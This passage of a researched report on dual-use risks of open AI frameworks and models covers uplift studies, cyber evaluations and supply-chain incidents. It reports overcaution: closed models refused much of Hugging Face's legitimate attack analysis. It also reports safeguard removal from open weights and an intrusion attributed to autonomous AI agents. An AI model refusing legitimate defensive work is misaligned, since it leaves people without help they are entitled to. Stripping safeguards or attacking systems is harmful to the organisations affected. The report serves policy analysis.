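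The interviewees were all men, mostly from the United States and Europe. Half had programmed for at least seven years, but their median experience with AI was two years. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Widder and colleagues chose this project because its leaders had publicly condemned abusive uses, and one of the leaders posted the invitation to take part. People who made abusive videos had little reason to volunteer. The interviews therefore reflect the views of relatively conscientious contributors, and contributors to other deepfake programs may care less about misuse.

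Many interviewees held the user responsible for any harm. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive picture, and several compared it to Photoshop. Many also thought that stopping their work would achieve little, because the original algorithm was already available and other programs did the same thing. One leader believed that someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election, and said that without it that person would have used a competing program.

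This informal version of the marginal-risk argument may well be correct for each project alone, but not for all the competing programs together.

The project's leaders published a statement against unethical uses, refused to help anyone making pornography, and banned people who asked for such help. They had practical reasons as well as moral ones, because Google had removed the project from its search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page. The rules affected only people who needed help and were honest about why. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and overlooked them because the reports helped him improve the software.

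### What contributors thought a licence could prevent

The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run the software for any purpose and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. The project's leaders complained that the licence left them almost no control. Widder and colleagues point out that the leaders had chosen it themselves, though they could no longer change it without the consent of many anonymous contributors. A moderator said that giving up open-source status would "kill the project", which depended on volunteers.

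Torch's BSD licence also allows every use. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) says that losing control over what others do with the code is "kind of the point" of open licences. Some developers have written "Ethical Source" licences that forbid harmful uses. Widder and colleagues recommend studying whether these work, but their interviews provide no evidence on this because nobody in the project had tried one. Enforcing such a licence would mean acting against people who often hide their identity.

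The leaders had also considered a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify the videos as fake. They decided against both because anyone could delete them from the code. They also feared that users would move to an unrestricted copy with no rules or moderators, and the project would lose what influence it had.

One interviewee thought a filter could still stop many people. He argued that people who want abusive videos mostly care about the result, not how the software works, so only very good programmers would remove the filter. That is plausible unless one of those programmers publishes an unfiltered copy, which anyone could then use without knowing how to remove the filter.

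Another interviewee noted that some deepfake services process pictures on their own servers and can reject nude images. Users never receive the software, so they cannot remove the filter. The same is true of a hosted AI model, but not of one whose weights anyone can download.

Openness did help the contributors with another kind of harm, hidden malicious code. One described a closed-source deepfake program in which someone had hidden code that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Anyone can look for such code in an open-source program. Widder and colleagues conclude that open source makes developers accountable for faults in the software but does little about harmful use of software that works as intended. Shevlane and Dafoe's theory predicts a similar divide.

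The maintainers of a framework have even fewer options than these contributors. A deepfake program has an obvious abuse that its leaders can condemn and might try to filter. PyTorch performs much the same multiplications whether a program swaps faces or looks for tumours, and a user who asks for help with an error need not reveal which one they are building. Widder and colleagues mention a guide to using TensorFlow responsibly that tells developers to ask whom they are building for, a question TensorFlow's own developers could hardly answer. Widder and colleagues leave open whether a framework's maintainers have the same ethical options as the deepfake project.

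### A drug-design model and toxic compounds

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that a model meant for finding medicines could also propose highly toxic compounds. Two of the paper's authors worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which owned the model. According to *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), the model could design thousands of compounds at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX within hours.

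The work began as a thought experiment and became a "computational proof", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), which called it a wake-up call for the field. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the researchers also briefed the White House's science office. Lentzos told the magazine that the research could be a useful starting point for policy.

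Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the threat of AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough such agents. If an attacker can already choose among known poisons, the marginal risk from a list of new ones may be small, unless the new ones are easier to obtain or harder to detect.

Urbina and colleagues showed that specialists could quickly turn a useful model towards harmful designs. Patja and colleagues call these designs "weapons", which is too strong, because a program's prediction that a molecule is toxic may be wrong and someone would still have to make the substance and use it. Urbina and colleagues used a model their company already had, so they did not test whether releasing a model or a framework would give anyone else the same ability.

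### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who have a model with similar people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison among 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

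The researchers gave each participant a goal and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Participants had to work out the steps and choose the materials themselves, and could try as often as they liked. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

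The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, a difference of one person is little evidence that the models had any effect.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and so had the biologists and experienced forecasters who predicted the outcome in a companion study.

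| Share of participants completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The low completion rates made the trial much less informative than planned. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is therefore evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but not against a smaller one that could still matter.

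The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with language models and 62.5% without, a difference that passed the threshold. But people who keep attending may differ from those who stop, and the researchers compared several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely.

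After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models may therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

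Participants with language models also got further through the tasks. A larger share of them than of the group without them succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This could matter outside the trial, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set each task separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make the steps work together.

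### Why good test scores gave novices so little help

Language models do much better on written biology tests than these results suggest. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving practical problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not make full use of this ability because they did not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

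The participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. More practice with the models, or better models, might have changed this. The trial used models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with a few newer ones added before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

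The trial also barely tests Shevlane and Dafoe's prediction that people of middling ability gain most, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Within this narrow range, earlier experience of biology made no clear difference to the effect on growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. A trained laboratory technician might have gained much more than the participants did, by spotting and correcting bad answers.

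Hong and colleagues also did not compare open models with closed ones. All the companies whose models they used were allowed to supply closed models, and the comparison group had no language models. The trial therefore measured how much language models add to what people can do with the internet. The effect of publishing a model's weights would depend on what people could already do with closed models, which the trial did not vary.

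The trial did resemble open release in one respect, because the companies' safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for danger, were switched off. Someone who runs downloaded weights can also do without this screening. Open models have probably caught up with those in the trial, since AISI's report puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If so, an attacker could get a similar model without any company's permission, though novices might find it just as hard to use.

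### How far open models trail in cyber attacks

Researchers can directly test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, because the work takes place on a computer. In July 2026 AISI compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models' lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

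AISI used two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical job outside security, and the hardest suited a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. In the second kind, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network by itself. One attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

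| Open-weight model | Comparable closed models on the short tasks | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but it understates how far V4-Pro lags on the longer attack. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyber attacks. AISI places less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. It also acknowledges that a model may stall because it cannot keep track of a long plan, even when it has the technical skill for the next step.

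The open models were cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with V4-Pro, which might partly compensate for its lower ability, though not on a step it can never complete.

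A lag measured in months also does not show how much better the leading model is. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, at best matched models from February. AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will repeat the April advances as quickly.

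AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Part of the test used 41 flaws from the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. The open models were improving, but defenders with access to the best closed models still had an advantage.

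AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep such an advantage and that better models would not shift the balance towards attackers. AISI's tests support the first assumption for now, but they do not test the second because the simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

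### Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

A company can monitor use, block requests and ban users only when it runs the model on its own servers. After the weights are released, the main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI reports that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of the two open models. V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but the testers still got it to attempt them. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without refusing, according to The Decoder. These models may have had weak safeguards, so their behaviour does not prove that stronger safeguards would fail.

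An investigation in May 2026 by the Financial Times and an organisation called Alice provides more direct evidence. It found that removing the protections of major open-weight models took only minutes, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast's second-hand report is weaker evidence than AISI's account of its own test, but the two agree. Both also fit the deepfake contributors' expectation that users would remove any restriction built into software they could change.

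Developers could still make it slower or more expensive to remove a model's refusals, which might deter some people. AISI expects a combination of measures in training, testing and access to reduce the risk, but acknowledges that no current approach guarantees safety. Even so, a developer that publishes weights today should assume that some users will have the model without its refusals. A safety test of the unaltered model would underestimate what those users can do with it.

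### When closed models refused to help a defender

The absence of restrictions can also help defenders. In July 2026 attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents. The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted AI to help them work out what had happened.

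They first used leading closed models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of the attackers' commands and code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part of that work".

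Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from activity meant to mislead. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they are attacked.

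GLM-5.2 was also the most capable at cyber attacks of the open-weight models AISI had tested by then. It processed attack code without refusing, which made it useful to Hugging Face and would also make it useful to an attacker.

The attack did not depend on public weights. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model the attackers had used. Five days later OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to an evaluation of its own models. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying the attack involved several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. Both were closed. Keeping weights private evidently does not prevent harm when the developer loses control of its model.

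This is a single case, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. Its account is still credible on the main point, since the company says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Closed-model companies could reduce the problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified defenders. Those defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company, and a small organisation might not get approval in the middle of an attack. It might also lack the hardware to run a large open model.

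### Applying the results to a framework

None of these researchers varied access to a framework, so their numbers cannot be applied to PyTorch. The deepfake interviews are the most relevant because they concern code that people share and modify. They show why maintainers feel unable to prevent abuse, but 11 interviews cannot establish how much abuse the code made possible. The drug-design demonstration shows that a useful tool can have a dangerous application, but this is true of almost any general-purpose tool and does not show whether releasing one increases harm.

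Hong and colleagues' method could in principle be used to study a framework. Researchers could ask two groups of programmers to build the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous system, and give only one group PyTorch. If the other group could use TensorFlow, the trial would measure how much easier PyTorch makes the task than its closest substitute does. If the other group had no framework at all, the effect would probably be huge, but no company can now recreate that situation by withholding its code.

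AISI's tests compare models, not the software used to build them. Developers of both open and closed models can use the same free frameworks, so differences in their scores probably come more from training, data and compute. Repeated tests can track how quickly dangerous abilities spread, but they cannot show how much slower the spread would have been without free frameworks. Similarly, Hugging Face needed software as well as weights to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but nobody knows how it would have managed with different software.

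A study of whether a framework helps attackers or defenders more would need to measure how much of each side's work is programming, and how much time the next-best free framework would have saved them anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a framework halves programming time. An attacker who spends 10% of their time programming would finish 5% sooner, while a defender who spends 60% would finish 30% sooner. If the percentages were reversed, the attacker would gain more.

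## Incident reports: attacks through PyTorch and the packages around it

A framework can also put its own users at risk. They install PyTorch along with dozens of other packages, and harmful code in any of them can do whatever the users' own programs can, because it runs with the same permissions.

### How one package reaches many computers

Python programmers usually install software with pip, a program that downloads packages by name from a free public store, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Most packages need others, called dependencies, which pip downloads automatically. A supply-chain attacker can upload a harmful package to PyPI, either under a name that other software lists as a dependency or as a new version of a package people already trust. The harmful code usually runs when a user's program loads the package.

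Attackers mostly want credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens that give a program access to cloud computers, private code or paid AI services. Some of these credentials belong to people who publish packages, so stealing them can let attackers tamper with those packages too.

PyTorch is so widely used that a single break-in can reach many laboratories, whereas an attacker would have to break into each framework separately if the laboratories had written their own. Wide use also helps defenders, because more people have a reason to look for faults and one repair fixes the problem for everyone.

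### The false dependency of December 2022

PyTorch's maintainers publish stable versions for general use and "nightly" versions with the latest changes, mainly for testing. In 2022 the nightly version for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers kept on their own download site. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Pip gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's site, so it installed the malicious one, and the attacker did not have to break into PyTorch's code or accounts.

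According to PyTorch's notice, the attack exposed people who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. Users of the stable version were not affected. The false package could copy system settings, the keys people use to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then send them to an outside server. It did this only if a program loaded it, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package probably lost nothing. The notice gives no number of victims.

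The maintainers learned of the malicious package on the afternoon of 30 December, and the notice does not name who discovered it. They renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat. They also withdrew the nightly packages that relied on the old name and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious copy. Reserving the old name on PyPI beforehand would have taken almost no effort and prevented the attack.

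### Two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning

PyTorch Lightning is a separate project that gives PyTorch users simpler commands for training models. People download it about 8 million times a month, according to *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave* (Plate, 2026). On 30 April 2026, attackers published two versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, that stole credentials. Both versions carried the real package's name, so users who checked the spelling would have noticed nothing wrong.

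The second version appeared 13 minutes after the first, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. It contained the same malware, with small changes to avoid detection. The malware started silently as soon as a program loaded Lightning. It searched for credentials for GitHub and for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, and was designed to publish infected versions of any other software that the stolen tokens could reach. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack appeared to extend a campaign that had begun the day before against packages related to the software company SAP.

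Socket, a company that scans newly published packages, flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload, according to Hopper (2026). Resecurity reports that they were published between 12:45 and 13:27 UTC and detected at about 13:30, about 45 minutes after the earliest upload. PyPI's administrators quarantined the whole project that day. Lightning's official advisory gives no clock times, so the exact period of exposure is uncertain.

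Hopper gives an average of 311,000 Lightning downloads a day, or about 9,700 in 45 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions, so the number of infected computers was probably much lower.

The cause is also uncertain. Sonatype blames a compromised publisher account, but the project's official advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, said the cause was still under investigation as of its last update on 12 May. The project told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every credential that might have leaked, and rebuild affected systems. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10.

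### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets an application use language models from many companies through one interface. It is separate from PyTorch but available from the same package repository. It often holds the keys to several paid AI services. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

The attack in March began when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but not all at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua thinks the attackers may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

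LiteLLM's automated release system ran Trivy as a safety check. According to the company's explanation in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the system was not set to use a particular version of Trivy, and it ran the scanner in an environment that also contained the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March.

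Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package crashed his computer. A bug in the malware had made it start copies of a process endlessly. Trend Micro, a security company, said "We got lucky", because better-written malware might have gone on collecting credentials unnoticed.

Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. Integrity360, another security firm, says FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 and PyPI quarantined the project at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. If the discovery time is right, 40 minutes is too short, because the packages would have been gone half an hour before anyone discovered the attack. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. At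 the average rate, that is about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes or almost 400,000 in three hours, again including downloads of safe versions.

The damage continued after PyPI removed the packages. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's appearance in the archive does not prove that anyone later broke into its systems.

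By October LiteLLM had strengthened its release process. It signed its packages digitally and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, to publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on 21 October an attacker made LiteLLM's own system build, sign and publish a malicious version. The team had temporarily given more people release rights that week so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers.

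According to the company's first report, the attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to change and start the release process, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete the records. The login tokens apparently came from the logs of an internal copy of LiteLLM that was open to the internet. The altered process took its code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen. LiteLLM later warned that parts of this report were inaccurate or incomplete, but confirmed that its own system had signed the malicious version.

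That version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, were available for about 50 minutes longer.

### A model file that could run code

In April 2025 a security advisory described a flaw in PyTorch itself. An attacker could exploit it by persuading someone to open a malicious model file, without tampering with any package.

PyTorch's function for loading model weights, torch.load, traditionally relied on Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Someone can therefore write a file that looks like a model but runs commands when a user opens it.

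PyTorch's developers added a safer setting for loading files, called weights_only, and later made it the default. It was meant to accept only simple data, such as tensors, lists and dictionaries, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*. PyTorch's documentation described loading with this setting as safe. Ji'an Zhou, whom Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* credits with the discovery, found that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on, so people who had followed the official advice were also exposed.

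OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) dates the public record to 18 April 2025 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and was fixed in version 2.6.0. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), it was not on the list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is reassuring but doesn't prove that no one used it, since a victim may never connect a stolen password with a model file opened weeks before.

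The danger came from the combination of a popular framework and freely shared weights. People who downloaded models from Hugging Face or elsewhere had to trust whoever had uploaded them, a risk that researchers who used PyTorch only to train models from scratch did not face. Safetensors, a file format the PyTorch Foundation now hosts, avoids the problem because it stores arrays of numbers and descriptions of them, with no instructions to run, but it protects users only if the people who share models adopt it.

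### Whether many readers make code safer

Supporters of open source often argue that open code is safer because many people can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond popularised the idea in the late 1990s by claiming that enough readers will make every bug easy to find. One of the deepfake developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed made a similar argument about hidden malware. The argument holds only if someone inspects the part of the code that contains the bug or malware.

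| Case | Where the harmful code or flaw was | How long users were exposed | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch dependency, December 2022 | A false package on PyPI | About five days | People who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Packages uploaded to PyPI | Less than a day | People who installed either malicious version |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Packages uploaded to PyPI | 40 minutes or three hours, depending on the source | People who installed either malicious version |
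| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Package and Docker images built from a lookalike repository | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI; about 2 hours 34 minutes for Docker | People who installed or ran the malicious version |
| Model-loading flaw, published April 2025 | PyTorch's own public code | Until they updated to version 2.6.0 | People who opened a malicious model file |

Reading the projects' official source code would not have revealed any of the four attacks, because the code users installed could differ from it. The malicious versions of Lightning had no matching release on GitHub, according to Hopper. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at the security firm Endor Labs found malicious code in LiteLLM's March packages that was missing from its public repository. In October, the official source for the affected version was also clean.

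Outsiders could still inspect the packages, because anyone can download them from PyPI. Socket's scanner found the Lightning malware this way within an hour. These cases therefore support a narrower version of the argument, in which mostly automated scanners inspect the finished packages. The March attack on LiteLLM is weaker support, since a user noticed the malware only because it crashed his computer.

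The model-loading flaw fits Raymond's claim better, because the faulty code was public, an outsider found the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it. But the flaw was in a setting that people used specifically for protection, and it survived even though PyTorch had thousands of contributors and far more users. Few of the people who could have inspected the code had both the skill and a reason to do so.

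Attackers can also interfere with the public discussion that open projects rely on. According to Integrity360, the attackers in the March incident used automated accounts to flood the GitHub page where people were discussing the attack. They then used stolen maintainer accounts to close the report as "not planned". Anyone who looked only at the report's status could have thought the maintainers had dismissed it.

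These incidents do not show that closed tools are safer. A fair comparison would need the number of flaws in similar open and closed tools, and how long each went unnoticed. Outsiders cannot count the flaws in a company's private code, and the company can often fix one without announcing it. An open project usually reveals its fixes when it publishes the new code, so a longer list of known flaws may only mean that more of them became public. Closed software can also carry attacks to its users. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a closed network-management program from SolarWinds and went undetected for months.

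Many closed products contain open packages, so a company that publishes none of its own code can still install a compromised version of LiteLLM. In October, LiteLLM's enterprise customers were unaffected because they received the software through a private registry that the attacker had not reached. An organisation can also set up a separate delivery route like this for open code.

### Defences and who pays for them

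The model-loading flaw largely fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that ordinary software flaws favour defenders, although users still had to install the new version. OpenCVE lists a separate security update from Debian, a version of Linux that distributes its own copies of software, so PyTorch's own release did not reach everyone automatically. Stolen credentials are harder to deal with. PyPI can remove a malicious package within hours, but every affected user must find and replace the keys it may have copied.

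The simplest defence is to pin each package to a fixed version and wait before accepting a new one. After the March attack, LiteLLM began pinning the tools in its release system and planned a waiting period before upgrades. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious versions of Lightning and LiteLLM, but not the malicious PyTorch dependency of 2022, which was available for about five days. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, and it depends on someone else examining the new version in the meantime.

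LiteLLM also separated the parts of its release system and began to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. It published its first version from the rebuilt system on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Digital signatures confirm who built a package and that nobody has altered it since, but the October attack showed that they cannot confirm that the builder started with safe code. LiteLLM has since adopted a signing method that does not need a stored key, which leaves attackers less to steal. That change alone would not have prevented the October attack, because the company's genuine release system did the signing.

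Having fewer dependencies reduces the risk too. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the package that the French AI company Mistral provides for connecting to its models. LiteLLM reported that it was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service without that package.

These defences cost money, even when the software is free. LiteLLM brought in Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate the March attack and advertised for a security engineer. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that LiteLLM also hired Veria Labs to audit its software and began paying people who report serious flaws. In November it announced that another security firm, Trail of Bits, had helped strengthen the software. LiteLLM's paying enterprise customers help fund this work, but a volunteer who maintains a small package that PyTorch users need may have no such income.

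Security companies do some of the inspection for free, partly because discoveries advertise their products. Sonatype, for example, ends its report on Lightning by recommending its own monitoring service. The non-profit organisation that runs PyPI removes malicious packages for everyone. Large companies provide engineers and equipment to PyTorch through its foundation. A chip maker that makes PyTorch faster on its own chips gains a benefit its rivals do not share, but better security protects the rivals' customers equally, so each company has some reason to leave the expense of security to others.

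In October LiteLLM also announced a private registry to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release, and it opened the registry on 12 November, according to its list of announcements. The company reasons that attackers with AI agents can study a published fix, work out the flaw and exploit it before most users have updated. If so, publishing a fix no longer favours defenders as clearly as Shevlane and Dafoe expected in 2020. LiteLLM promises to publish every fix eventually, but until then an organisation without access to the registry has to keep running the flawed version, usually without knowing about the flaw.

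## Case histories: what FAIR released, restricted and withheld, 2015 to 2023

FAIR gave away its Torch modules in 2015. It later published some programs in full, shared others only with researchers it had approved, and kept a few to itself. In most cases it gave a reason for its decision.

### A Go program released and a poker program withheld

In May 2018 FAIR released ELF OpenGo, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind had published the method behind its champion program AlphaGo Zero, and FAIR wanted an open version that other researchers could study and build on (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). FAIR published the code and the trained model under a BSD licence. The program won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. It also won 198 of 200 games against LeelaZero, then the strongest Go program available for public download. FAIR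 first reported a score of 200 to 0, but LeelaZero's developers drew attention to the result, and FAIR found that its set-up had given LeelaZero too little time. It reran the games and corrected the score the day after the release.

The trained model was more useful to most people than the code. According to Facebook's *ELF OpenGo*, training took 2,000 GPUs and 15 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, while playing took a single GPU. In February 2019 FAIR added a retrained model, the 20 million practice games behind it, and a Windows version for Go players. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) describes the first version as widely adopted by researchers for comparison with their own programs, though this is the laboratory's judgement of its own work.

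Five months later FAIR and Carnegie Mellon University announced Pluribus, the first program to beat leading professionals at six-player poker, but did not release its code. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated what each alternative would have earned. If its current strategy earned 10 chips on average from some position and raising would have earned 25, it added 15 to a running total for raising, called the regret, and raised more often from that position in future. Many repetitions produced a rough strategy for the whole game. In a real match, Pluribus refined this strategy by searching a few moves ahead, assuming that each player might continue in any of four styles.

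Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won about 5 chips a hand after a statistical correction for luck. Facebook (2019) equated this to about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost less than $150 at cloud prices, which a cheat with a copy could have won back in about nine minutes at those stakes.

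Noam Brown, the FAIR researcher who developed the poker program Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, told Business Insider that they had withheld the code "in part because of the potential impact on the poker community". Players might stop trusting online games if any opponent could be a superhuman program. Brown thought similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse.

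The phrase "in part" allows for another reason, which may have been licensing. Sandholm had founded two companies with exclusive licences to technology from his university laboratory, one for poker, business and medicine and the other for defence and intelligence. Pluribus contained large parts of that technology and code. Facebook disclosed the licences but did not say whether they affected the decision. The licences might have prevented FAIR from publishing the full program even without concerns about cheating.

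The researchers did publish a detailed account of the method, with an outline of the program's steps, so a skilled programmer could try to rebuild Pluribus and would not need much money to train it. Withholding the code mainly stopped people who could run a poker program but not write one. This group falls into Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" for code and probably includes many would-be cheats.

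People can cheat at online Go too, but LeelaZero was already good enough to help most players do so before FAIR released ELF OpenGo, which was much stronger. Go players also usually have less money at stake than poker players. A release can therefore make a much stronger program available without adding much harm.

### Language models for approved researchers

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which began in February 2019, was a compromise between these two decisions. OpenAI published the smallest version first and three larger ones over the next nine months, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. When it released the largest version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, although researchers had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Either the danger was small or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since a reader cannot easily tell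 who or what wrote a fake review. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI the option to stop before the largest version, though others were already reproducing it.

Facebook, by then renamed Meta, released its Open Pretrained Transformer (OPT) language models in May 2022. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which had from 125 million to 30 billion weights. The largest, OPT-175B, had 175 billion, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and was available only on request and for noncommercial research. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) cited preventing misuse as a reason for the restriction. It also argued that researchers could not properly study bias and toxic language in large models without direct access to one.

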